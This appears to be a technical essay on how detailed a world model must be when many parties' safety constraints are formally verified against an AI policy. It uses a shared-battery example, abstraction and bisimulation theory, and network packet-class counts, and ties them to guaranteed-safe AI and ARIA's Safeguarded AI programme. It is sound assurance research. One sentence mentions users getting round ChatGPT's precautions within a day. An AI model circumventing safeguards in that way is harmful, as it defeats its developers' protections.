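# How Detailed a World Model Must Be When Many Parties' Constraints Are Verified Against It

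## World models, parties' constraints and abstraction

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers already use it on operating-system kernels, compilers and aircraft controllers. An AI system that acts in the physical world is harder to verify because the requirement usually concerns something outside the software, such as whether a battery runs empty or a vehicle hits someone. The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change the world. A detailed world model often has too many possible states to check, so verifiers work on a smaller model that groups many states together. How much they can group depends on the requirements, since the smaller model must still distinguish the situations mentioned in them. This is often easy with one requirement, but with dozens from people who care about different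 things, the smaller model may become large.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to supply evidence of this kind. Their framework combines a world model with a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They consider testing alone insufficient because it can find faults but cannot rule them out. They point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got round its precautions within a day.

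"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for people to read. A proof that a constraint can never fail is at level 9 or above, because it gives a bound of zero, relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably keeps to its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and each step is an hour, a proof covering a full day guarantees that the policy keeps to its specification with probability at least about 97.6%.

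Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the required level of detail only briefly. They say the world model must describe the world at a "level of granularity that is sufficient for expressing the safety specifications" of interest, and that the adequate level depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. A footnote adds that a more abstract model may make verification more tractable but may also make predictions less accurate. The model must also cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate the world's behaviour, which means allowing everything the world might do and perhaps more. Because people are difficult to model, the paper proposes giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against all of them.

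All this is manageable while there is a single specification to look at when choosing the level of detail.

### Where the constraints come from

There is rarely a single specification. The framework defines specifications as encoding society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle through collective deliberation. In one of the paper's examples, an AI allocates computing power in a data centre. The tenants have business agreements, the law may cap how much computing anyone can use, and the operator needs protection against intruders. Each demand concerns different facts about the same machines.

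The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59m into Safeguarded AI, a programme that rests on the same ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised version of the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand an application and keep another AI within agreed specifications there. He warned that a recipe for AI systems that certifiably obey any specification would also serve specifications that some of the affected people had no part in writing. The programme therefore reserved a work area for stakeholders to deliberate and bargain over specifications.

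The call for proposals in that area, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4m and cited "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". Its suggested methods included merging several specifications, each about reaching some states and avoiding others, into one score for a whole course of events. They also included mapping the Pareto frontier, the set of policies on which no party can do better without another doing worse. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six funded teams, including one on aggregating safety preferences and one on deliberative specifications. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists balancing competing preferences among the same research areas as world models with formal guarantees.

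Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme from Dalrymple, and in May 2026 she published a second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She still wants groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and looks for quantitative bargaining solutions. She now asks that these solutions also work when information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain.

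Much of the rest of the 2024 plan has changed. ARIA cancelled the machine learning area, which would have adapted frontier models to the gatekeeper's tasks, and moved the £18m for fine-tuning into the mathematical toolkit. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. Ammann also judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient. Applications start with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

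ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22m in total. It also confirms that ARIA has dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment such as energy grids. Grid balancing remains on the list of possible demonstrations. Neither the new thesis nor the programme page reports a case in which several parties' formal constraints were verified together. The closest example is a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, which interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

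There is theory, though, on how to turn many people's judgments into one boundary. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) asks which options a society should permit when each person reports how good every option is and whether it is acceptable at all. (Markus Brill, a co-author, is the researcher ARIA names for its project on aggregating safety preferences.) Any number of options may pass, including none. The paper's rule for protecting minorities lets a group S, out of n people, block an option if every member disapproves of it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − |S|/n of the options to it. A quarter of the voters can thus block an option that they all disapprove of and all place in their bottom quarter.

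Dong and colleagues mention the dispatch of autonomous energy grids as a decision of this type, but their experiments use five datasets on matters such as elections, AI ethics and moral choices, none of which involves a verified world model. The work helps to decide whose objection counts. How much effort it takes to verify what people then agree on is a separate question.

Bargaining may not reduce the detail the world model needs by much. If four parties combine their demands into a single score, the score still depends on everything they care about, so the world model must represent all of it. The required detail falls when a party gives up a constraint altogether, or when two parties agree to state theirs in the same terms.

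### A battery with four parties

An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, makes the terms concrete. An AI runs a battery that a neighbourhood shares. At the start of each hour the world model records four values:

- the battery's charge, from 0 to 100;
- the hour, from 0 to 23;
- the load on the feeder, the local power line, from 0 to 100;
- the pending order (charge, discharge or none), which the battery carries out during that hour.

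A *concrete state* assigns a value to every variable. There are 101 × 24 × 101 × 3 = 734,472 concrete states, which a computer can enumerate easily. A real grid would have many batteries and feeders, and each additional variable multiplies the total.

A *transition* is a move from one state to a possible next state, here an hour later. The battery carries out the pending order, which raises or lowers the charge by 10, but never above 100 or below 0. The load rises or falls by at most 10. Near the end of the hour the *policy*, the fixed rule by which the AI chooses its actions, reads the new charge and the current load and issues an order for the following hour. It orders charging only if the next hour is night (22:00 to 06:00), the charge is at most 80 and the load is at most 70. It orders discharging only if the next hour is day and the charge is at least 50. The system starts with a charge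 between 50 and 80 and no order pending.

In the state with charge 60, hour 21, load 65 and no order, the next hour is night and both readings are low enough, so the policy may order charging. The rules permit this order but do not require it, so a checker must consider both possibilities. The next load can be any of the 21 values from 55 to 75, so the state has 42 possible successors. The model assigns no probabilities to them, and a proof must cover every one.

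Four parties each contribute a constraint. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a state, and a constraint's *vocabulary* is the set of predicates it contains.

| Party | Constraint | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Charge never falls below 40 | "charge is at least 40" |
| Fire officer | Charge never rises above 90 | "charge is at most 90" |
| Residents | No discharging at night | "it is night", "the order is to discharge" |
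| Grid company | No charging while load exceeds 80 | "the order is to charge", "load exceeds 80" |

All four are *safety properties*, meaning that each requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run of the system is enough to show a violation. "The battery must eventually return to 80" is not one, because however long the charge has stayed low, it might still recover. In formal methods, "safety" refers only to the first type. Dalrymple and colleagues use it more loosely, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their form.

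The policy meets all four constraints. Discharging starts from 50 or more and removes 10, so the charge never drops below 40. Charging starts from 80 or less, so the charge never exceeds 90. The policy checks the next hour before it orders a discharge, which satisfies the residents' constraint. It orders charging only when the load is at most 70, so the load can be at most 80 in the hour when charging happens. If a neural network replaced these rules, or there were a few more batteries, the argument would not fit in a paragraph.

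### Abstract states and false alarms

An *abstraction* groups the concrete states into *abstract states*. For the hospital alone, the obvious grouping has two abstract states, one containing the 443,592 concrete states with charge at least 40 and the other containing the remaining 290,880. The abstraction has a transition from one abstract state to another whenever a concrete state in the first can move to one in the second.

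With transitions drawn that way, the abstraction is *sound*, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the original model. If no run in the smaller model reaches a bad group, no run in the original reaches a bad state. This guarantee can be lost if a modeller represents each group by a typical state, such as charge 70 for everything from 40 upwards. One discharge takes 70 to 60, so the smaller model would have no transition into the low group, and the hospital would appear to be proved safe even under a policy that discharges at 45.

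A sound abstraction can produce false alarms, as it does with the hospital's two groups. The upper group contains states with charge 45 and an order to discharge pending. Such a state moves to 35, so the smaller model has a transition from the upper group to the lower one. A checker that starts the battery at 60 will report that the charge can fall below 40. The report is wrong because the policy never orders a discharge when the charge is below 50, so no run of the original model passes through charge 45 with that order pending. This is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that the abstraction allows and the original model does not. It arises because the upper group combines charge 45 with charge 85, and states with a pending discharge with states that have no order.

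So when the abstraction is sound, the loss of accuracy in the footnote of Dalrymple and colleagues can cause false alarms about the original model but not false reassurance. *Refinement* splits groups of states until a false alarm disappears. For the hospital, the split has to separate states by whether a discharge is pending and by whether the charge is at least 50. That split does not remove the fire officer's false alarm, which comes from charge 85 with an order to charge pending.

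## What a set of predicates requires of an abstraction

Removing the hospital's false alarm required splitting a group of states at charge 50. That threshold comes from the policy and appears in no party's constraint, so a modeller cannot work out the right groups from the parties' predicates alone. How much the predicates matter depends on what the smaller model is for.

A modeller may want an abstraction to express a constraint, which means that each of the constraint's predicates is plainly true or false in every abstract state. The modeller may also want to prove the constraint soundly, so that a pass on the abstraction guarantees a pass on the original model, or to preserve its exact truth value, so that it holds on the abstraction if and only if it holds on the original. Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* calls the one-way guarantee weak preservation and the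 two-way guarantee strong preservation. An abstraction can express a constraint without preserving its truth value. The hospital's two groups, for example, express its constraint perfectly and still produce a false alarm. An abstraction can also support a sound proof of a constraint that it cannot express.

### Existential abstraction

The rule for drawing transitions in the battery example comes from *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994). The paper treats starting states the same way, so a group is a starting state if at least one concrete state in it is. This is usually called *existential abstraction*, because it requires only that one such state, or one possible move between two groups, exists. Among all sound abstractions that use the same groups, it has the fewest transitions. Adding more keeps the abstraction sound, which is useful when the exact set takes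 too much computation to find. Clarke and colleagues verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states by working from a program's text instead of its full list of states.

Their preservation theorem says that any requirement about what happens on all runs is true of the original model if it is true of the abstraction. To prove this for safety properties, let h(s) be the group that contains the concrete state s, and suppose the original model has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in a violating state. The group h(s₀) is a starting state of the abstraction because s₀ is a starting state of the original. Each move from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ gives the abstraction a transition from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁). So h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a run of the abstraction that ends in a group containing a violating state. If the checker finds that no run of the abstraction reaches such a group, the original run cannot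 exist.

The theorem also covers "on every run the charge eventually returns to 80", although extra transitions often make such a requirement harder to prove. It does not cover claims that some run exists. For example, the hospital's abstraction has a transition from the lower group to the upper one, because a battery at 35 with an order to charge goes to 45. In the abstraction, one hour can therefore always bring the charge back to 40 or more, but this is false for a real battery at 20.

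Clarke and colleagues note that proving the absence of deadlock therefore means proving the stronger property that the system will make progress. In a footnote, they add that one of them, unnamed, "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might".

### A limit inside a group

The proof above requires the checker to count a group as violating whenever it contains at least one violating state. The other states need not violate anything, so a group may include states on both sides of a party's limit.

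Suppose a modeller rounds the battery's charge to the nearest ten, keeps the pending order and drops the hour and the load. Charges from 35 to 44 form one group, and those from 45 to 54 form the next. With eleven charge groups and three orders, the abstraction has 33 states instead of 734,472. The hospital's limit of 40 falls inside the group from 35 to 44, so this model cannot represent the hospital's constraint, and the checker counts the whole group as violating.

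A slightly more cautious policy orders discharging only at a charge of 60 or more. The group from 55 to 64 includes such charges, and discharging moves the battery from this group to the one from 45 to 54. Every charge there is below 60, so the policy never orders a discharge from that group and the charge goes no lower. This proves the hospital's constraint, although neither its limit of 40 nor the policy's threshold of 60 lies on a boundary between groups. In effect, the checker has proved that charge never falls below 45, which the model can express and which implies the constraint.

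With the original threshold of 50, the same check fails. The policy may order a discharge at charges from 50 to 54, so the abstraction has a transition into the group from 35 to 44. This is a false alarm, because the real charge never falls below 40. The table shows the results for other thresholds, and for the mistaken check that counts the straddling group as permitted because its rounded value is 40.

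| Policy discharges from | Lowest charge in the original model | 35–44 counted as violating | 35–44 counted as permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or more | 45 or more | passes | passes |
| 50 to 54 | 40 to 44 | fails | passes |
| 45 to 49 | 35 to 39 | fails | passes |
| 44 or less | 34 or less | fails | fails |

Counting the group as violating causes false alarms for thresholds from 50 to 54. Counting it as permitted is worse, because policies that let the charge fall to 35 would then pass verification. Narrower groups would shrink the range of false alarms, and a group boundary at exactly 40 would eliminate the false alarms that come from grouping.

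A proof can also need distinctions that the constraint does not contain, as with the hospital's split at 50. Clarke and colleagues give an example from software, a program that finds the parity of a 16-bit number, that is, whether it has an odd or even number of ones. At each step, the program adds the lowest bit to a running parity and then drops that bit from the number. The main requirement is that the parity of the remaining number, combined with the running parity, never changes. Grouping numbers by parity is enough to express this requirement but not to prove it, because the effect of each step depends on whether the dropped bit is a one. Clarke and colleagues grouped the numbers by both parity and lowest bit, which reduced 65,536 values to four groups, and the verification took a few seconds.

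### Unknown as a third answer

A checker that counts doubtful groups as violating reports the same failure whether the policy is at fault or the model is too coarse. Bruns and Godefroid (1999), in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, separate the two cases by adding a third truth value, "unknown". They wanted to check systems too large for a tool to explore fully, so they represented everything unexplored by a single state in which every predicate is unknown. A checker can also treat a predicate as unknown when the model leaves it out.

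Three-valued logic ranks false lowest, unknown in the middle and true highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. The checker runs two ordinary checks. The pessimistic check treats every unknown as false, and if the requirement still passes, the answer is true. The optimistic check treats every unknown as true, and if the requirement still fails, the answer is false. Otherwise the answer is unknown. One search can do both checks, so the work still grows in proportion to the size of the model.

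The last two columns of the table show these two checks for the hospital. For thresholds from 45 to 54 the answer is unknown, because half of those policies are safe, half are not, and the 33-state model cannot distinguish them. That model does not include load, so "load exceeds 80" is unknown in every state. The grid company's constraint forbids charging while the load exceeds 80. Where no order to charge is pending, the constraint holds whatever the load, because the forbidden condition is "false and unknown", which is false. Where an order is pending, the constraint's value is unknown, and since the policy does sometimes charge, the overall answer is unknown too. If the policy never charged, the checker could prove the grid company's constraint on a model without the load predicate.

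Bruns and Godefroid prove that a definite answer, true or false, also holds for every more complete version of the model. Their theorem requires the two models to match step for step and to differ only in how many predicates have a definite value. Existential abstraction adds transitions, which breaks the step-for-step match. The predicate is known everywhere on the hospital's two groups, yet both checks fail, so the procedure would return "false" for a constraint that the policy meets.

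A "true" result remains reliable for requirements about all runs. For a reliable "false" result, the model needs a second set of transitions, which contains a move from group a to group b only if every state in a can make it. Models with both sets are called may/must abstractions. According to *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* (Godefroid, 2013), they can both prove and disprove any requirement in temporal logic with the same amount of computation as ordinary sound abstractions, which can only prove requirements about all runs.

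The third value can also appear even when the answer is certain. In the group from 35 to 44, "the charge is at least 40 or it is below 40" evaluates to unknown because both halves are unknown. *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) fixes this by defining the answer as unknown only if one way of filling in the missing information makes the requirement true and another makes it false.

### Exact answers and partition refinement

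If the abstraction has to give the same answer as the original to every question in the parties' vocabulary, two states may share a group only if no such question can separate them. The condition for this is *bisimulation*. Two states are *bisimilar* if some relation links them such that any two linked states

- agree on every predicate, and
- can match each other's moves: whatever move either state makes, the other has a move to a state linked with the result.

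Bruns and Godefroid cite Hennessy and Milner's theorem that, in models where each state has finitely many successors, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of a basic logic. These formulas combine predicates with statements about what can happen next. Merging each set of bisimilar states into one gives the smallest exact abstraction, the *quotient*.

Paige and Tarjan (1987), in *Three Partition Refinement Algorithms*, describe how to compute it:

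1. Start from the groups that the predicates define. With several parties, these are the common refinement of all their predicates, in which two states share a group only if they agree on every predicate of every party.
2. Look for a set S, made of one or more current groups, that splits some group because some of its states can move into S and others cannot.
3. Divide each such group into the states that can move into S and the states that cannot.
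4. Repeat until no set S splits anything.

Each round of splitting adds at least one group, so a model with n states needs at most n − 1 rounds. The order of the splits doesn't affect the result, which is the coarsest exact grouping. It is exact because, once no more splits are possible, all states in a group can move to the same groups.

For the battery, the common refinement of the four vocabularies has 36 groups: three bands of charge, day or night, three orders, and load above 80 or not. The algorithm can be illustrated with the clock alone and the residents' predicate "it is night". It starts with two groups, night (the eight hours from 22 to 5) and day (the sixteen hours from 6 to 21). S is first the night. Hour 21 splits off because it is the only day hour that can move into S, and hour 5 splits off because it is the only night hour that cannot. S is next the single hour 21. Only hour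 20 leads to it, so 20 splits off, and then 19 does. After twenty rounds of this kind, which split both the day and the night groups, every hour is alone. This one yes-or-no predicate requires a model with all 24 hours because each hour is a different distance from the next nightfall.

Two groups of states are enough to prove the residents' constraint: those with a discharge pending at night, and all others. The policy never issues an order that leads from the second group into a violation.

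The charge splits in the same way. Where a discharge is pending, a battery at 40 to 49 can drop below 40 and one at 50 or more cannot, which puts a boundary at 50. During the day, a battery with a discharge pending can have another one pending an hour later only if it starts from 60 or more, which adds a boundary at 60. Later rounds add 70, 80 and 90. Clarke and colleagues had this kind of growth in mind when they wrote that exactness "generally allows very little simplification". They left out most of the details of exact abstraction for that reason. (Their own condition is stricter still, as every state in one group must be able to move to every state in the other.)

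The plain algorithm takes time proportional to m × n, where m is the number of transitions. Paige and Tarjan reduced this to m × log n. When a set S consists of several groups, their version scans only one group that holds at most half of S and uses stored counts to work out the split for the rest. Each state is therefore scanned at most log₂ n + 1 times, which is 20 for the battery's 734,472 states. But the algorithm still needs a list of every transition in the original model, and when a world model is too large to check directly, that list is usually too large as well.

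### Two exact models that do not add up to one

Even if each party has an exact abstraction for its own predicates, overlaying these abstractions does not necessarily produce one that is exact for all parties.

When the world model has probabilities, the matching condition becomes numerical. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) defines it for a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities of moving to the others. Two states may share a group only if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group. Partition refinement still works, and *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) describes how it splits a group according to each state's probability of moving into a chosen group. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of a breach is at most 1%".

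Suppose two parties, A and B, have one constraint each. From state s, the system moves to a state where both constraints are broken or to one where neither is, each with probability 1/2. From state t, it moves to a state where only A's constraint is broken or to one where only B's is, each with probability 1/2. In both cases, the system then stays in the state it reached.

| Chance of a breach | From s | From t |
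|---|---|---|
| A's constraint | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B's constraint | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one of the two | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1/2 | 0 |

A's exact model records only whether A's constraint is broken. It merges s and t because each leads to a breach of that constraint with probability 1/2, and B's model merges them for the same reason. Overlaying the two groupings gives five groups, the four outcomes and one group containing both s and t. The exact model for the combined vocabulary has six, because only s can reach the state where both constraints are broken. The five-group model cannot give a correct probability that at least one constraint breaks, because that probability differs between s and t. Each party can still rely on its own model for its own risk, and only questions about the two constraints jointly require separating s and t.

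The same thing happens without probabilities, when s can lead to "both broken" or "neither broken" and t can lead to "only A's broken" or "only B's broken". To match the moves of s and t, party A pairs "both broken" with "only A's broken", while party B pairs it with "only B's broken", so no pairing works for both parties.

If every state has exactly one successor, the future of a state is a single sequence, and two states are bisimilar for A exactly when their sequences agree on A's predicates at every step. If the sequences also agree on B's predicates at every step, the states are bisimilar for the combined vocabulary, so overlaying the separate quotients gives the combined quotient. The clock is a model of this kind. For such models, Paige and colleagues' *A Linear Time Solution to the Single Function Coarsest Partition Problem* gives an algorithm that computes the quotient in time proportional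 to the number of states.

A fixed policy in a fully predictable world would also qualify. The battery does not qualify, because the load can change in 21 ways from most states. The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind do not qualify either, because they give each person a set of possible behaviours.

### Whether a sound abstraction must distinguish every predicate

An abstraction can be sound without distinguishing all the predicates in the constraints. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness by comparing how the abstract model and the world model move, without reference to predicates. An abstraction with a single state that can only move to itself is sound for any world model. It is also nearly useless, because it can prove a safety constraint only if no state of the world model violates it.

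A sound abstraction can still be too coarse for a proof. Every state that the original model can reach lies in a group that the abstraction can reach, so the proof fails if any group contains both a reachable state and a violating one. For the policy that discharges from 50, charge 40 is reachable and charge 39 is a violation, so the abstraction needs a boundary exactly at the hospital's limit. The same policy also reaches the limits of charge 90 and, while charging, load 80, so the abstraction needs exact boundaries there too. If the policy discharged only from 60, the lowest reachable charge would be 50, and the lower charge boundary could lie anywhere between 39 and 50. Avoiding mixed groups is necessary but not always sufficient, as the hospital's first two groups showed.

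A proof may not need every predicate, even when the policy runs up to every limit. It only has to separate reachable states from violating ones, and a predicate matters only so far as it helps to do that. For example, the two groups of states used to prove the residents' constraint do not separate day from night when no discharge is pending.

The claim does hold if people want to read every party's predicates off the model in every state. No group may then mix states that differ on any predicate, so the common refinement is the coarsest possible grouping. The claim also holds if the model must answer every question in the combined vocabulary exactly. In that case, partition refinement starts from the common refinement and adds any further boundaries the system's behaviour requires.

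## How many abstract states a combined vocabulary produces

The common refinement of the battery's four vocabularies has 36 groups. The vocabularies contain six yes-or-no predicates, which have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of answers, but some of these are impossible. The charge cannot be both below 40 and above 90, which rules out 16 combinations. Orders to charge and to discharge cannot be pending in the same hour, which rules out 12 of the remaining 48.

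A modeller who only wants to know which constraints a state violates needs fewer groups. A state either meets or violates each of the four constraints, which makes 16 combinations, but only nine can occur. This is because the constraints form two pairs, each with three possible outcomes instead of four. No state violates both the hospital's constraint and the fire officer's. No state violates both the residents' and the grid company's either, because the residents object only to discharging and the grid company only to charging.

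### From n + 1 groups to 2ⁿ

A new predicate, including one added by refinement, adds one group for each existing group that it cuts in two. "Charge is at least 50", which the hospital's proof needed, cuts only the 12 groups with charge from 40 to 90, so the count rises from 36 to 48. "Load exceeds 60" would instead cut the 18 groups with load of 80 or less, giving 54. A predicate about something the model does not yet record, such as whether the power line is under repair, cuts all 36 groups and doubles the count.

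The number of groups that n predicates produce depends on how the predicates are related. If they are all thresholds on one variable, each new threshold splits only the band it falls in, so n different thresholds produce n + 1 groups. Twenty parties who each set a different limit on the charge therefore need 21 groups. If the predicates are independent, meaning that every combination of answers is possible, each one splits every group in two, so n predicates produce 2ⁿ groups. Twenty independent predicates produce 1,048,576 groups.

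The count can also fall below n + 1, because predicates can repeat each other and a variable cannot have more groups than it has values. The pending order, for example, has at most three groups, however many predicates describe it. The form of the predicates matters too. Seven thresholds divide the charge into eight bands, but seven predicates that each test one binary digit of the charge separate all 101 values. Constraints about binary digits are unlikely, but parties with irregular lists of permitted hours could divide the clock in a similar way.

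The numbers of bands on different variables multiply. Twenty thresholds on the charge alone give 21 groups, while five thresholds on each of four variables give 6⁴ = 1,296.

### Predicates that combine variables

Some constraints relate several variables. For example, an emergency planner might want the charge to exceed the load by at least 20. This is a linear predicate, which compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. Its boundary is a straight line for two variables, a plane for three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane for more.

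With n linear predicates over d variables, the number of groups is at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. To see why, let R(n,d) be the largest possible number of groups, and add the last boundary to the n − 1 that are already there. The new boundary is a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The old boundaries cut it into at most R(n−1, d−1) pieces, and each piece divides one existing group in two. So R(n,d) is at most R(n−1,d) + R(n−1,d−1). The sum above obeys the same rule with an equals sign, because C(n,i) = C(n−1,i) + C(n−1,i−1), and it equals 1 when there are no predicates or no variables. States that lie exactly on a boundary add no groups, since a tiny shift of the boundary puts them clearly on their own side.

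Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, although three yes-or-no answers about which side of each line a point is on have eight combinations. Two lines that cross make four regions. A third line meets them at no more than two points, which divide it into at most three pieces, and each piece adds one region.

The table gives the bound for twenty linear predicates.

| Variables | Largest number of groups |
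|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

If the number of variables stays fixed, the number of groups grows fairly slowly as parties join. Going from 20 to 40 predicates over three variables raises the bound from 1,351 to 10,701, whereas 2⁴⁰ is more than a trillion. If each party brings a new variable, d grows as fast as n, and the bound is 2ⁿ. Ten parties who each care about a different variable can need 1,024 groups, almost as many as twenty parties who share three variables. The number of variables the parties mention is therefore a better first guide to the size of a shared model than the number of parties.

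### Constraints about the past

All these predicates divide states that the world model already has. Suppose the battery's manufacturer forbids discharging the battery for three hours in a row. No predicate on a state can express this, because a state records the pending order but not the earlier ones. The policy can violate the constraint by taking the charge from 80 to 70, 60 and 50 over three consecutive hours, even though each hour is acceptable on its own.

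To check the constraint, the modeller adds a *monitor*, a small automaton that runs beside the model and records the history needed to check it. This one counts how many hours in a row the battery has already discharged. The count is 0, 1 or 2. A discharge raises it by one, any other hour resets it to 0, and a third discharge in a row sets off an alarm and stops the checker.

Each state of the whole system now combines a concrete state with a count. The state with charge 60, hour 12, load 50 and a discharge pending appears three times, once for each value of the count, and only the copy with count 2 leads to an alarm. Excluding the alarm state, the model grows from 734,472 states to 2,203,416, and the number of groups grows from 36 to at most 108.

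The numbers of monitor states also multiply, so ten monitors with three states each have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Together with the 36 groups, that makes up to 2,125,764 abstract states, almost three times the original model's 734,472 concrete states. Predicates alone cannot produce more abstract states than there are concrete states, because they only divide the concrete states into groups.

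Fewer combinations of monitor states can occur when the monitors follow related events. If another party limits how many hours in a row the battery may charge, its monitor and the manufacturer's have nine combinations, but only five can occur because at most one of the two counts can be above 0. Parties who need to remember the same thing can share a monitor.

The wording of a constraint can greatly change how many states its monitor needs. "At most six hours of discharging per calendar day" needs seven states, for a count from 0 to 6 that resets at midnight. "At most six hours of discharging in any 24 hours" has no reset, and a monitor that records which of the previous 23 hours were spent discharging must distinguish up to 145,499 patterns.

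### Packet classes in computer networks

Nobody has measured these counts for many parties' constraints on a world model, but computer networks offer a comparison. A network's routers contain huge numbers of rules, all of which are predicates on the same objects, packets. Forwarding rules determine where a packet goes next, and access-control rules determine whether it may pass. Both depend on fields in the packet's header, such as its source and destination addresses. The five most commonly used fields total 104 bits, so they have about 2 × 10³¹ possible combinations of values.

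In 2013 Hongkun Yang and Simon Lam defined *atomic predicates*, which are classes of packets. The UT Austin Networking Research Laboratory's *Atomic Predicates for Network Verification* defines them as the smallest set of non-empty, non-overlapping classes that covers all packets and in which every filter in the network lets through exactly the packets of some of the classes. Two packets are in the same class exactly when every filter treats them alike, so the classes are the common refinement of all the filters. A verifier can number the classes and replace calculations on sets of headers with calculations on short lists of integers.

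In *Practical Network-wide Packet Behavior Identification by AP Classifier*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2015) combined the rules into one predicate per output port or access-control list, then counted the classes for Stanford University's campus network and for Internet2, an American research network. In *APKeep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) give a count for Purdue University's network.

| Network and type of rule | Rules | Predicates | Classes |
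|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, forwarding | 757,170 | 507 | 494 |
| Stanford, access control | 1,584 | 71 | 21 |
| Internet2, forwarding | 126,017 | 161 | 216 |
| Purdue, both types | about 3.5 million | not given | 4,160 |

Internet2's 161 predicates could in theory produce 2¹⁶¹ classes but produce only 216, not far above the n + 1 classes that n nested thresholds produce. Stanford's forwarding predicates produce fewer than n + 1, so many of them must repeat each other or be combinations of the same few classes. Predicates for ports on the same router also rarely overlap, because the ports mostly handle different packets.

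These figures are lower than a shared world model would produce, for two reasons. First, routing software computes most forwarding rules from a common plan, so they are more regular than the demands of independent parties. Purdue's access-control rules are real, but Zhang and colleagues generated its forwarding rules by shortest-path routing. Second, the Stanford and Purdue figures come from keeping forwarding and access control in separate sets. A single set for all Stanford's rules could have up to 494 × 21 = 10,374 classes instead of 515. Zhang and colleagues keep the sets apart because one access-control rule on a range of port numbers can split every class that the forwarding rules have produced.

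APKeep's results also show that the number of classes depends heavily on where a tool draws the boundaries between them. Some older tools give each class a contiguous range of values in every field, so they draw a boundary wherever a rule's condition begins or ends. In a smaller version of the Stanford data, 686 access-control rules raised the number of these classes from 2,283 to more than 15 million. APKeep, which merges classes that every filter treats alike, had 515. On the Purdue data, the older method produced more than 104 million. Zhang and colleagues obtained the older method's counts with their own extension of an existing tool, which they acknowledge may not be the best possible extension. The battery shows a smaller difference of the same kind, with 36 groups for the predicates inside the constraints and nine for the constraints themselves.

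### The "explosion of atoms"

Merging does not always keep the number of abstract states small. *NDD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) describes an "explosion of atoms" in data centres that run virtual networks on top of a physical one. Packets there have an inner header for the virtual network and an outer header for the physical one, and the verifier has to handle six fields.

Each rule usually concerns one field or very few, and different rules concern different fields, a property Li and colleagues call field locality. At Purdue, only 25 of 392 access-control lists match more than one field. A rule about the outer destination address applies regardless of the inner one, so it splits every class that the inner addresses have created. The number of classes therefore multiplies from field to field, as it does when each party brings its own variable.

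The remedy is to compute a separate set of classes for each field, so that the number of classes to store is the sum over the fields instead of the product. The battery would then need 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10 classes instead of 36, and twenty parties with one independent yes-or-no variable each would need 40 instead of 1,048,576.

A verifier still has to represent sets of packets defined by several fields at once. Existing tools do this with a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one header bit at a time. Li and colleagues add a second diagram on top, in which each node tests a whole field and each outgoing edge is labeled with a set of that field's classes. Diagrams for different packet sets can then share the parts that concern a single field.

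The tests of the method used data-centre networks synthesised from the designs of production networks. The table compares APKeep with its original diagrams, KatraR (a tool for layered networks) and APKeep with the new diagrams. Network size is the number of leaf routers, the routers that servers connect to.

| Leaf routers | Original APKeep | KatraR | APKeep with per-field classes |
|---|---|---|---|
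| 6 | 28,077 classes, 4.36 GB | 5,467 classes, 0.17 GB | 112 classes, 0.01 GB |
| 10 | did not finish | 25,542 classes, 2.88 GB | 195 classes, 0.01 GB |
| 500 | did not finish | did not finish | 11,544 classes, 7.19 GB |

KatraR's count grew almost fivefold as the number of routers rose from 6 to 10. The per-field count grew about 103-fold as the number of routers rose 83-fold, from 6 to 500, which is close to linear.

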